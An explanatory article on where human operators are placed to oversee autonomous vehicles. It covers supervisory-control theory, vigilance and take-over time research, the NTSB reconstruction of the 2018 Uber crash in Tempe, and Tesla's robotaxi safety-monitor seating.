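# Where human operators are placed to oversee autonomous systems

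## What it means to oversee an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them without a person commanding each movement. Self-driving cars are the best-known kind, but driverless trains, aircraft on autopilot and many factory robots also qualify. Most of these machines still have operators, the people who help run the system from aboard it or far away. Operators of the same machine can work from very different places, as Tesla's robotaxi service shows. In the San Francisco Bay Area, people sit behind the wheel and drive, according to UA.News' *Tesla launches robotaxi service in San Antonio*. In Austin, Texas, where the service opened in June 2025, an employee sat in the front passenger seat instead, as Landymore recounted in *There’s Reportedly a Car Secretly Following Every Tesla Robotaxi*. Tesla emptied that seat in January 2026, and Hurd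 (2026), in *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’ Are Accompanied by Cars*, described staff following the robotaxi in another vehicle. Other employees work at desks and can drive the car over a data link. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) lists three crashes that happened this way.

The arrangements differ mainly in how much the employee can see and how quickly they can act on it, while the car stays almost the same.

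### Supervisory control

Engineers call this supervisory control, by analogy with a manager who gives staff general directions, leaves them to work out the detailed actions, and receives summaries back. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a US National Research Council workshop, give a strict definition. One or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer itself closes the control loop. Closing the loop means measuring the result of one's own action and using it to correct the next, as a lane-keeping system does when it detects a drift and steers back. A broader definition also includes computers that only condense data for a display, or that turn a short command into detailed movements without checking the results. A supervisor may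 not be able to tell whether the computer is closing the loop, because everything the supervisor sees and does passes through the computer.

Sheridan and Hennessy break the supervisor's work into a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the experience. Sheridan's later, much shorter account in *Automation* adds diagnosis between monitoring and intervening. A supervisor can plan a route or learn from past mistakes in any office, but location starts to matter in the middle of the cycle.

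Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example is an elevator attendant who sees a passenger about to step in while the doors are closing and presses the "door open" button. The attendant can see the doorway and reach the button, the doors move slowly, and reopening them harms nobody. Few supervisors of robotaxis or aircraft work in conditions this favorable.

Even an attendant's press of a button involves several steps. The operator has to see the sign of trouble, understand it, decide to act, reach the control, use it, and wait for the machine to respond. In *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) divide a remote operator's mental work more coarsely into sensing, planning and acting, and warn that the psychological model behind their scheme does not capture all of human thinking. The sequence is still useful for comparing seats, because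 the steps run roughly in order and a delay at one delays the later ones. The car's braking distance is the same wherever the operator sits, but the delays before braking differ. An employee in a following car loses time at the first step because the robotaxi blocks the view of whatever is in front of it. An employee at a desk sees the street late because the picture has to cross a network, and the command back to the car is delayed for the same reason. A person in the passenger seat sees and understands about as well as a driver would, but may have no useful control to reach for.

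### Who has to notice the problem

In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, proposes six roles, each with an on-site and a remote version. People who work with automated vehicles tend to argue over whether a remote employee is a "driver" or an "assistant", which Koopman thinks is the wrong question.

| Role | What the person does | On site | Remote |
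|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Keeps at least one control loop going, such as steering | Driver of an ordinary car | Remote driver with a wheel at a desk |
| Supervisor | Watches, and steps in unasked when safety requires it | Driver watching over a lane-following feature | Person with a video feed and replica controls, or only a stop button |
| Decision-maker | Answers a question that the system raises | Occupant who approves a lane change | Remote assistant who judges whether a light is red or green |
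| Responder | Sorts out an open-ended problem after the system gets stuck or crashes | Crew that travels to the scene | Team that plans a way out for a stuck car |
| Standby | Stays ready to take up another role | Crew waiting near the vehicles | Pool of staff in a call center |
| Maintainer | Keeps the equipment fit to run | Depot worker who charges, cleans and repairs | Technician who diagnoses a warning over the link |

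Koopman uses "operator" only for someone who is continuously controlling the machine; in the wider usage, all six are operators. "On site" and "remote" also differ slightly from their everyday meanings. People are on site if they are in or near the machine, or can travel to it, and can get at its physical controls. They are remote if they work through a data link. Koopman therefore counts a supervisor in a chase vehicle as remote, even a few car lengths behind. Shi and colleagues point out that J3016, the driving automation standard from the engineering body SAE International, even allows a "remote driver" to sit inside the vehicle, provided that person is not in the driver's seat and does not use the built-in controls. Several other frameworks require a remote driver to be outside the vehicle.

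The distinction that does the most work in Koopman's scheme is between the supervisor and the decision-maker, and it turns on who has to notice the trouble. If the person must notice it and step in, the job is supervision. If the machine must notice it and ask, the person is only supporting a decision. Suppose a robotaxi takes a red light for green and its software registers no doubt. It sends no question. A remote assistant who waits for questions, however alert and well trained, offers no protection against that error, and protecting against it is exactly what a supervisor is for. The price is that a supervisor has to keep watching all the time, while an assistant can attend to a car only when it calls. (Koopman adds that an assistant's answers still carry a responsibility for safety, which much of the industry disputes.)

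Job titles do not reliably show which of these a person is doing. Shi and colleagues count it as "remote assistance" when an assistant monitoring a car notices, unprompted, a defect that calls for shutting the car down. By Koopman's test that person is supervising, and a company that relies on assistants to catch such defects needs to give them enough time and a good enough view to do so.

Shi and colleagues instead distinguish remote assistance from remote driving by what the vehicle does with the person's input. If the input feeds the software's perception or planning, and the software still does the driving, this is remote assistance. If it goes straight to the controllers or actuators that move the car, it is remote driving. The operator's equipment does not determine which it is. For example, a car that cannot tell a shadow from an obstacle could take a turn of a remote steering wheel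 to mean "go around it", without the wheel directly moving the car.

Human oversight does not always fit neatly into either advising a vehicle or driving it. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, told Senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that its remote staff give guidance which its software can accept or reject. But the same letter, Electrek reports, describes a tool that lets a specially trained employee prompt a stuck car to creep forward at 2 mph at fixed steering angles. Waymo says it has never used the tool outside training. Moving a car this way is far from ordinary driving, but it is closer to driving than advising the car about a traffic light.

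Roles can also change during an incident. In July 2025 a Tesla robotaxi in Austin would not move forward, and the safety monitor (an employee aboard who is not there to drive) asked for support. A remote employee took over, accelerated, turned left, went up a curb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In Koopman's terms, the remote employee went from standby to operator. The monitor's role is harder to describe, because that person had been supervising software and was now aboard a car controlled by a remote colleague.

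### Why the automation level does not settle it

J3016 sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5 according to how much of the driving task the system performs on a sustained basis. The driving task means steering, controlling speed, and detecting and responding to objects and events. At Levels 1 and 2, a human driver still does part of it. A Level 4 system does all of it, but only within its operational design domain, the conditions its designers built it for.

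At low levels of automation, the level nearly determines where the person has to be. DSHR's Blog (2026) gives Level 2 status as the reason Tesla's two-seat Cybercab had a human at the controls on California roads. At higher levels, the level determines very little. Koopman points out that companies sometimes have people drive Level 4 vehicles by hand during testing, use advice from remote staff, send crews to stuck cars and keep more people on call. All of these arrangements are compatible with Level 4, because the level describes the software's share of the driving, not the jobs around it.

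Moving a supervisor to a different seat does not change what the software can do, but press coverage sometimes treats the move as a change in the level of automation. According to ArenaEV's *New data reveals how often Tesla's Robotaxis hit trouble*, Tesla's system "now qualified as a higher level of automated driving" because the supervisor had moved from the driver's seat to the passenger seat. If that supervisor still has to catch the software's mistakes, the job is the same as before, with fewer controls to do it with.

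### Position, visibility and redundancy

How well an oversight arrangement can work depends on three properties. Position is where the operator is relative to the machine and the controls that can change what it does. Visibility is what the operator can perceive of the surroundings and of the machine's state and planned actions in time to respond. Redundancy is a second person, control or channel that can do the job if the first one fails. Automated systems can separate these properties, while an ordinary car with a driving instructor combines them, because the instructor sits in front, looks through the windshield and has a second brake.

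A safety monitor in the front passenger seat with only a stop button can see the road about as well as a driver but cannot steer. The button therefore helps only when stopping is the right response. It usually is when a pedestrian is ahead, but not when the vehicle is on a railroad crossing or a truck is closing in from behind.

A remote driver can have full control of a vehicle without being at the scene. In May 2026 a Tesla Model Y stopped on a dead-end street in Houston, and a remote employee with full driving controls tried to get it out. The car went onto a grassy slope at 2 mph and struck what Tesla described in its report as a "hidden tree stump". Someone in the driver's seat might have missed the stump too, but could have stepped out to look. In January 2026 another remote employee drove a robotaxi into a construction barricade in Austin at about 9 mph. Engadget's *New crash data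 highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* notes that a safety monitor was aboard for that crash and for another in which a remotely driven robotaxi hit a fence. In both cases, the person with the controls and the person at the scene were in different places. These crashes show that full controls are not enough to prevent a collision, but they cannot show that remote driving is more dangerous than the alternatives, because Tesla does not disclose how often its remote staff take over and so no crash rate can be calculated.

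A second supervisor protects against the first one's lapses, but not against a fault they share. If two remote supervisors watch the same car on separate screens, each with a stop button, one can act when the other looks away. But if both screens depend on one data link and it fails, neither supervisor can see or stop anything. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables both a safeguard and its backup. Any protection at that moment has to be on the vehicle already, and Shi and colleagues list a safe stop on loss of connection among the functions that a remotely operated car may carry.

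### Bainbridge's ironies

Even an operator who is well placed and has a clear view may fail to step in. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic account of why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial process plants, with examples from the flight deck. The paper begins with a designer who regards people as unreliable and wants to remove them from the system. The designer automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody has thought much about supporting. These are mostly monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails.

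Taking over from an autonomous system is hard because skills decay without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent months watching may have become an inexperienced one. The operator also usually has to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill and a lighter workload than average. An operator who has to act at once also lacks a full picture of the situation. Bainbridge observed that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who takes over suddenly has no time to do this. Human factors researchers now speak of situation awareness, which means knowing what is around the system, what it means and what will happen next. Bainbridge used the term "working storage" for a closely related idea.

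Monitoring is arguably the harder task, though it looks easier. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails, and operators do not effectively monitor a machine that has worked acceptably for a long time. This tendency to watch a usually reliable system less closely than the task requires is now called automation complacency. The half-hour figure does not apply directly to supervising a robotaxi, because a lot happens on a city street, but very little of it is the kind of fault in the car that the supervisor is there to find.

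Requiring operators to keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention because, as Bainbridge noted, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Staging extra computer failures to keep operators alert teaches them to distrust the machine. Bainbridge preferred to give operators a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, since a good automatic controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control. The best automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

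Bainbridge still saw a role for human supervision. Where a process can safely run on for several minutes, a person has time to work out what is happening and respond. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, Bainbridge advised letting the machine shut itself down. For failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning, Bainbridge argued that only a reliable automatic response is adequate, and that if nobody can build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

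## Whether the operator can notice and act in time

Bainbridge would leave failures that unfold over several minutes to people and those that unfold in seconds to machines. Road vehicles produce both kinds. A robotaxi stuck behind a traffic cone can wait for help, while a pedestrian stepping into the road may leave two or three seconds. For any particular danger, an operator's intervention works only if

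time to notice + time to decide + time to reach the control + machine response time < time budget

The time budget runs from the first sign of danger to the last moment when an intervention can still prevent harm. Suppose a pedestrian comes into view five seconds before a car would hit them, and the car must start braking at least one second before that point to stop short. The budget is then four seconds. Because the budget already allows for the braking, the machine response time on the left covers only the lag between the operator's input and the moment the brakes or wheels take effect.

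| Term | What it covers | What moving the operator changes |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | From the first visible sign until the operator registers it | A blocked or delayed view lengthens it, but a perfect view does not make anyone look |
| Decide | Working out what is happening and choosing a response | Usually less than the view or the controls, though an operator with little context needs longer |
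| Reach | Getting a hand or foot to a control that can do the job | Almost nothing for a foot hovering over a brake; without end if no suitable control exists |
| Machine response | From the input until the machine starts to obey | Short aboard the vehicle; network delay adds to it from a distance |
| Time budget | Speed, sight lines, grip, brakes and the hazard itself | Nothing |

The delays add up, so a second saved in reaching the brake can make up for a second lost in noticing. But the total has to stay within the time available on bad occasions too, and an average is a poor guide to those.

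### When the machine gives a warning

Most experiments measure noticing, deciding and reaching together as "take-over time", which starts with a warning or a critical event on the road and ends when the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 such studies with 4,556 participants. Average take-over times across the 520 experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds.

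Much of that range comes from differences in what people were doing and how the car alerted them. In comparisons within the same experiment, holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds to takeover time on average, while a visual task that left the hands free added 0.29. Having the eyes closed beforehand added 1.19 seconds, and people took over 1.41 seconds faster after a sound or vibration than after a purely visual warning, though each of these two figures comes from five or fewer studies. Participants were also a second faster the second time they had to take over. This makes laboratory takeovers look faster than those at work, because most of the studies had the same people repeat the exercise, while a working supervisor's emergency may be the first in months.

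People also took 1.35 seconds longer on average with a large time budget than with a small one. Zhang and colleagues explain this by motivation: a driver with time to spare checks the mirrors and shifts in the seat before taking the wheel. So 2.72 seconds is neither a measure of how fast people can be nor a safe allowance.

Eriksson and Stanton's *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (2017) tested drivers without time pressure. In a simulator, 26 drivers either read a newspaper or monitored the automation until the vehicle asked them to resume control. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds at a simulated 70 mph, according to Eureka Magazine's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. A car at that speed covers about 60 meters in the shorter time and 800 in the longer. Some of the slowness was probably by choice, since nobody was in danger. But drivers with the newspaper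 were slower and more variable, and the University of Southampton's own announcement of the study, *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), urged designers to plan for the whole range of times instead of the average.

The warning is sound because take-over times bunch at the fast end and trail off in a long tail of slow ones. A car that allowed exactly the average time would fail a large minority of its drivers. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and propose that a car should predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer. They do not recommend simply making the buffer huge. Drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm, and their alertness can fade while they wait. (In this literature the "time budget" usually starts with the car's warning and ends when the automation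 reaches its limit or the car would crash, so a published budget of seven seconds is more generous than it would be under the definition above.)

It is uncertain how well these findings apply to real roads. Nearly all of the 129 studies used simulators, and only five used a real car. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 take-overs reported from four vehicle manufacturers that averaged 1.14 seconds, less than half the simulator figure. But the study averages may also make drivers look faster than they are. Zhang and colleagues point out that experimenters excluded people who never reacted from their averages, and that crashes come from the extremes, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. For that reason, they decline to derive a safe time budget from their own data.

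A warning also has to come early enough for the driver to act. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) tested two production-style systems in real vehicles that were drifting out of their lanes. On average, one system asked the driver to take over 0.56 seconds before the vehicle left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. The fastest of the 520 average takeover times in the meta-analysis was 0.69 seconds, so a driver who waited for either warning would be too late.

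### When the operator has to notice unaided

Where the same experiment tested people with and without a warning, the warning saved 0.58 seconds. Only 34 of the 520 averages came from conditions with no warning. They were slightly faster than the rest, 2.40 seconds against 2.75, but they came from different experiments, so the comparison is misleading. The 0.58 seconds probably understates the benefit of a warning on the road, because people who sit in a simulator for an hour expect something to happen, and anyone who misses the event entirely is left out of the average.

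*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) provides better evidence on unprompted interventions, drawn from 16,446 take-overs on ordinary roads by 364 drivers supervising Level 2 cars. After excluding planned turns, lane changes and stops at lights, it examines 6,206 take-overs in detail. Among those in which the driver braked or steered, 65.6% began while the automation was still engaged. These drivers were supervising in Koopman's sense, since they acted before the system switched itself off.

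The danger often continued after drivers acted. Wang and Zhou calculated the time to collision in 2,031 cases where the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. Time to collision is how long the two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of the cases, its lowest value in the five seconds after disengagement was lower than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. A take-over time that stops at the first touch of the pedal therefore omits the next second or so, when drivers press harder, and the time the car needs to slow.

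These drivers were volunteers whose cars ran or carried openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, so they may have been keener than most. A more serious limitation is that the dataset contains only take-overs, so it leaves out hazards that a driver failed to notice and that happened to pass harmlessly.

Vigilance experiments count the signals that observers miss. In 1943 the British Air Force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators were failing to spot German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the test he built to imitate the radar screen. A hand moved around a blank white face in regular steps, and the observer had to report the rare double steps. Over a two-hour watch, accuracy fell steeply in the first 30 minutes and then more slowly. *Revisiting the Concept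 of Vigilance* (2022) notes that even highly motivated people found it hard to keep up. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* (2019) cites a 15% drop in detection over half an hour for a monotonous task.

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, tested participants in a simulated automated car, where their only task was to watch the road for hazards for 40 minutes. Participants detected 30% fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), and reacted more slowly to those they did detect. They also rated the task as demanding and stressful. A follow-up by researchers from Texas Tech University, where the first study was done, and Rice University found that detection fell by up to 21% after 40 minutes, as Auto Dealer Today's *Study: Danger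 of Driverless Vehicles Grows With Time* (2019) reported. In Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019), Greenlee concludes that drivers have to stay alert until automation is completely reliable, and that the research clearly shows they do not.

Psychologists still disagree about what declines. People may become less able to tell a signal from the background, or they may keep that ability but become more reluctant to respond when unsure. Hemmerich and colleagues report that recent studies point more consistently to reluctance and momentary lapses than to a loss of perception. If this carries over to driving, supervisors who see a problem but hesitate may do better if their employer never penalizes unnecessary stops. That policy would not help supervisors who no longer see the problem.

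One experiment gives a more hopeful result. Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues (2016), in *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving*, had people look away at a visual task for various lengths of time, then showed them a road scene and asked them to press a button as soon as they saw a hazard. How long they had looked away made no difference to detection or reaction time, apparently because an imminent hazard straight ahead grabs attention by itself. But the result covers only people who are looking at the road again, and an operator who looks up with one second left has only that second to notice the hazard and respond.

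Less research has been done on people who supervise from a screen. In *Attune*, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) tracked the eyes of participants watching two robots on six video feeds and asked them afterward why their gaze had moved. What drew people's eyes varied from person to person, which suggests that one screen layout will not suit every supervisor. The study did not test how quickly people catch faults.

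### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental self-driving software struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee was in the driver's seat with a clear view and a full set of controls. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

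| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Traveling at about 44 mph | Looks down toward the center console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian about 350 feet (107 meters) away and labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Leaves a curve, 243 feet (74 meters) from the point of impact; expects the "vehicle" to stay in the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Relabels her a bicycle | Looking down |
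| 1.2 | Recognizes that a collision is imminent and holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
| 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Traveling at 39 mph | Turns the steering wheel |

The operator pressed the brake 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software detected the pedestrian for more than five seconds without correctly predicting her path. It switched its label for her between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and each change erased the record of her earlier movement. It also did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such people.

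Once the software recognized the emergency, its design relied on the operator to respond. To keep false alarms from causing needless hard braking, Uber's engineers had the software suppress braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The car gave no alert during that second. If the software could not avoid a crash within its braking limits by then, the car would sound an alert and slow gently, without braking hard to reduce the impact. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's path with its system working. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

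The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start to respond. It subtracted the 2.1 seconds that the SUV needed to stop from the time remaining before impact. That left 3.5 seconds from the first radar detection, or 1.9 from the end of the curve, where a driver's eyes would naturally have fallen on her. This calculation is slightly strict, because a braking car covers less ground each second. The SUV needed about 21 meters to stop from 44 mph, so an operator who braked at the NTSB's deadline would have stopped some 15 meters short of her. Measured by distance, an operator would have had about 2.7 seconds from the end of the curve.

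That is almost exactly the average take-over time in the simulator studies, which makes the margin look thin. But Uber told its operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, which should have cut the time to reach a control to almost nothing. However, commentary on the crash from the human-factors site Visual Expert cites a "nearly universal finding" that supervisors react more slowly the longer the automation has been driving, and this car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. The NTSB's conclusion that an attentive operator would "likely" have had enough time seems right, but it is not certain.

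The operator turned the wheel about a second after looking up, which is quick by the standards of the experiments and fits with what Glaser and colleagues found, but noticing had taken all the available time. A television show was streaming on her phone throughout the trip, and the inward-facing camera recorded her looking down toward where the phone was for 34% of the time the car was moving. The longest single glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road one lap earlier.

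The NTSB named the Uber operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, and Arizona prosecutors later charged her. The board called the distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, but also described her long glance away as deliberate. A deliberate glance can still result from complacency. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's test cars had driven it about 50,000 times, which is enough experience for someone to come to believe that looking away is harmless. The board had already found inattention and overreliance on automation in two crashes of Level 2 cars, at Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in January 2018.

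The NTSB also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture. The company forbade operators to use phones and had cameras that could have caught them, but managers rarely checked the footage. When they did, usually after someone had reported a problem, they found 18 operators using phones between April 2017 and February 2018. They retrained nine and dismissed nine. Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee sat in the passenger seat and noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave that job to the driver, with a tablet to make it simpler, so that it could put more test cars on the road. The NTSB concluded that the change added to the remaining operator's work and removed someone who might have seen the pedestrian or reminded the operator to look up.

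The driver's seat shortened every delay that an operator's position can shorten, but the operator still did not notice and act in time. Some of the remedies did not involve the operator. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it capped the cars at 25 mph. At that speed, an operator who first saw the same pedestrian from the same distance, at the end of the curve, would have had about six seconds to start braking instead of 2.7.

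### The case for removing the supervisor

A more radical conclusion one could draw from the Tempe crash is that people cannot stay attentive to a reliable machine, so companies should remove human supervision instead of trying to improve it.

1. People get worse at spotting rare events the longer they watch.
2. They watch less closely as a machine proves more reliable.
3. A supervisor will therefore miss many of the few faults that a good machine still has.
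4. Such a supervisor adds little protection, and designers who count on one leave out automatic safeguards that would have worked.
5. No practical measure makes people attentive enough.
6. So the company should take the supervisor out and spend the money on the machine.

The evidence for step 1 is strong, although a 15% to 30% drop in performance over about half an hour leaves most of it intact. Step 2 also has wide support. The NTSB cites studies of industrial monitoring, air traffic control and aviation crashes, and notes that people detect failures less well in systems that seldom fail. It sums up the research on monitoring automation by saying that "humans are very poor at this task". Step 3 follows, but its "many" could mean a quarter of the faults or nearly all of them.

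The argument starts to weaken at step 4. Even a poor supervisor catches some problems, and a few invented figures show how that affects the total.

| Dangerous faults by the machine | Share the supervisor catches | Faults that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 miles | 95% | 1 per 20,000 miles |
| 1 per 5,000 miles | 60% | 1 per 12,500 miles |
| 1 per 100,000 miles | 30% | 1 per 143,000 miles |

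Between the top row and the middle one, the software's fault rate falls by a factor of five, but the car becomes more dangerous because the supervisor's attention falls even faster. People who make the argument fear this pattern, and it is a good reason to worry about systems that are only quite reliable. But in every row the car would be more dangerous with nobody watching it. Removing the supervisor would make the same car safer only if the supervisor also caused trouble, for instance by grabbing the wheel at the wrong moment.

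The other half of step 4 fits Tempe closely. Uber's software held back its braking partly because a person was there to brake. Had nobody been in the seat, it is hard to imagine engineers accepting a car that detected an imminent collision and did not brake hard. But the remedy for a missing safeguard is to install it, which does not require removing the supervisor. Uber switched the Volvo's emergency braking back on, dropped the one-second suppression and put a second employee back in the car. The argument does establish Bainbridge's narrower point, that a supervisor's attention should never be the only protection against a danger that leaves a few seconds to react.

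Step 5 depends on how well the available measures work. Driver monitoring uses an in-vehicle camera to check whether the operator is watching the road. The system Uber adopted after the crash sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor, who reviews the video. The delay before the chime matters a great deal. In Tempe, a chime after three seconds would have come about three seconds before the impact, when the operator might still have had time to brake, but a chime after five would have sounded as she was already looking up. The system would have helped more earlier in the drive, since seven of her glances away from the road in the three minutes before the crash lasted at least three seconds, and each would have set off the chime and a report.

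A camera cannot detect whether a driver who is facing the road is taking it in. In a simulator study by Greenlee and colleagues, participants whose only task was to watch still missed more hazards as the drive went on. Driver monitoring is therefore a good remedy for phone use but does little about the slow decline in vigilance that Mackworth measured.

Shorter shifts are meant to deal with that decline. Before the crash, Uber allowed up to ten hours of driving, with a required break after at most four and a half. Afterward it limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two. This should help with fatigue, but vigilance falls most steeply in the first half hour, and the Tempe car had been on public roads for only 39 minutes when it hit the pedestrian. Matching the experiments would mean stints of perhaps 20 or 30 minutes, and a company would need many more people,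 or two in each car who trade places.

Giving the supervisor more to do addresses the boredom. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* lists dull tasks and rare events among the conditions that worsen the decline, and describes drivers in that state as likely to turn to something else, as the Tempe operator did. The added work would have to keep the supervisor's eyes on the road, unlike the event logging that Uber's operators already did on a tablet. Zhang and colleagues' figures for handheld devices suggest similar caution about tasks that occupy the hands. Bainbridge's preference for regular spells of manual control would keep the supervisor's eyes on the road.

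Finally, defenders of supervision can point to the test miles that passed without serious harm. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber recorded 37 other crashes and incidents involving its cars in automated mode. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, and in two more a passing pedestrian vandalized it. In one of the remaining two, the test car hit a bent post in a bicycle lane. In the other, the operator swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and struck a parked car.

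That record would look the same whether attentive operators quietly corrected the software many times, which the routine encounters with jaywalkers make plausible, or the software's mistakes seldom happened when a pedestrian was in the way. Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles driven, so even several million test miles without a death would be weak evidence of whether the supervision worked. A count of how often operators stepped in, and of the faults they missed that the cameras caught, would be much better evidence, but Uber's managers seldom looked at the footage.

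## Driver's seat, passenger seat or outside the vehicle

The Tempe operator had a steering wheel and a brake within reach but looked up too late to use them. A supervisor who sees the danger in time can also fail for lack of useful controls. Moving from the driver's seat to the front passenger seat hardly changes the view of the road, but it puts the pedals out of reach.

### Removing one control at a time

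If a robotaxi's controls were removed one by one, a supervisor in the driver's seat would have fewer and fewer ways to intervene, even if they kept the same view, never looked away and recognized every danger at once.

A supervisor who loses access to the accelerator and reverse gear can still steer and brake, which is enough in most emergencies, but can no longer drive out of the way of a train or a truck that is backing up.

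The operator loses the steering wheel next, which matters more at higher speeds because braking distance grows with the square of speed, while the distance a car covers during a swerve grows only in proportion to speed. For example, a car braking hard on a dry road might slow at 7 meters per second squared. If it can accelerate sideways at 5 meters per second squared, it needs about 0.9 seconds to move 2 meters to the side.

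| Speed | Distance to stop | Distance covered in a 2-meter swerve |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 13 meters | 12 meters |
| 65 mph | 60 meters | 26 meters |

On a city street the wheel adds almost nothing to what the brake can do. On a freeway, an operator who can steer still has a chance for another 1.2 seconds after it has become too late to stop. The time budget is the same in every seat as long as braking is the only remedy, but a wheel can extend it. (The table flatters the wheel a little, because a swerve needs an empty lane and a hard one at 65 mph can end in a spin.)

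A brake pedal lets the supervisor slow the car slightly, wait and release the pedal, whereas a stop button can only bring the car to a stop. If the button works through the driving computer, a fault in that computer may also disable it. A supervisor with neither a pedal nor a button can only call for support, which helps with problems that last for minutes. Without a way to call for support, even an alert, well-trained supervisor cannot intervene to prevent an accident.

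Real positions correspond roughly to stages in this experiment.

| Where the person is | Steer | Speed up or reverse | Brake | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's seat | Yes | Yes | Yes, as gently or hard as needed | Yes |
| Front passenger seat, Tesla in Austin | Possibly, by reaching across | No | Full stop, by button or touchscreen | Yes |
| Back seat | No | No | Only if the company installs a button | Yes |
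| Following car | Only over a data link | Only over a data link | Only over a data link | Yes |
| Rider in a Tesla Cybercab | No | No | Can request a pull-over | Yes |

The "possibly" in the second row comes from The Autopian's *Why Are Tesla Robotaxi Safety Drivers Sitting In The Wrong Seat?*, which judged that a monitor could probably grab the wheel but could not quickly reach the pedals. Grabbing the wheel may also have no effect. According to BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City*, the software in Tesla's unsupervised cars reportedly ignores a rider who pulls on the wheel. That makes sense as protection against a drunk passenger, but it would also prevent a monitor from steering if it applied to staff.

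### Tesla's changes of seat

When Tesla opened its Austin service in June 2025, it seated its monitors in the front passenger seat. They kept a hand on the door release, which observers took to be the emergency stop, and could also stop the car from the touchscreen. Tesla had not clarified exactly what else they could do, according to AutoGuide's *Tesla Robotaxis Are Officially On The Loose In Texas*. The cars avoided highways and complex intersections and ran only in clear weather. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the company was being "super paranoid" about safety, as The American Bazaar reported, which explains having a monitor aboard but not the choice of the passenger seat.

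The Autopian called Tesla's decision to move the supervisor out of the driver's seat "theater". Electrek's *Awkward Tesla Robotaxi incident proves they are putting optics over safety* agreed, arguing that a supervisor at the wheel would have had more ways to correct the car, and that the move served only to make the car look more independent than it was.

The critics are right that the passenger seat was the weaker position, but companies may have had a reason besides appearances for using it. A safety driver can correct small mistakes without anyone noticing. A monitor who cannot steer has to let the software finish what it started, so an uneventful ride with that monitor is better evidence of how the car would do alone. Understanding Robots, a newsletter on autonomous machines, similarly notes that a vehicle's record with safety drivers does not necessarily predict its record without them.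 But this is a reason to use the passenger seat late in testing. The Russian company Yandex did so in 2020, after a period with people in the driver's seat, and Waymo kept its safety drivers until October of that year.

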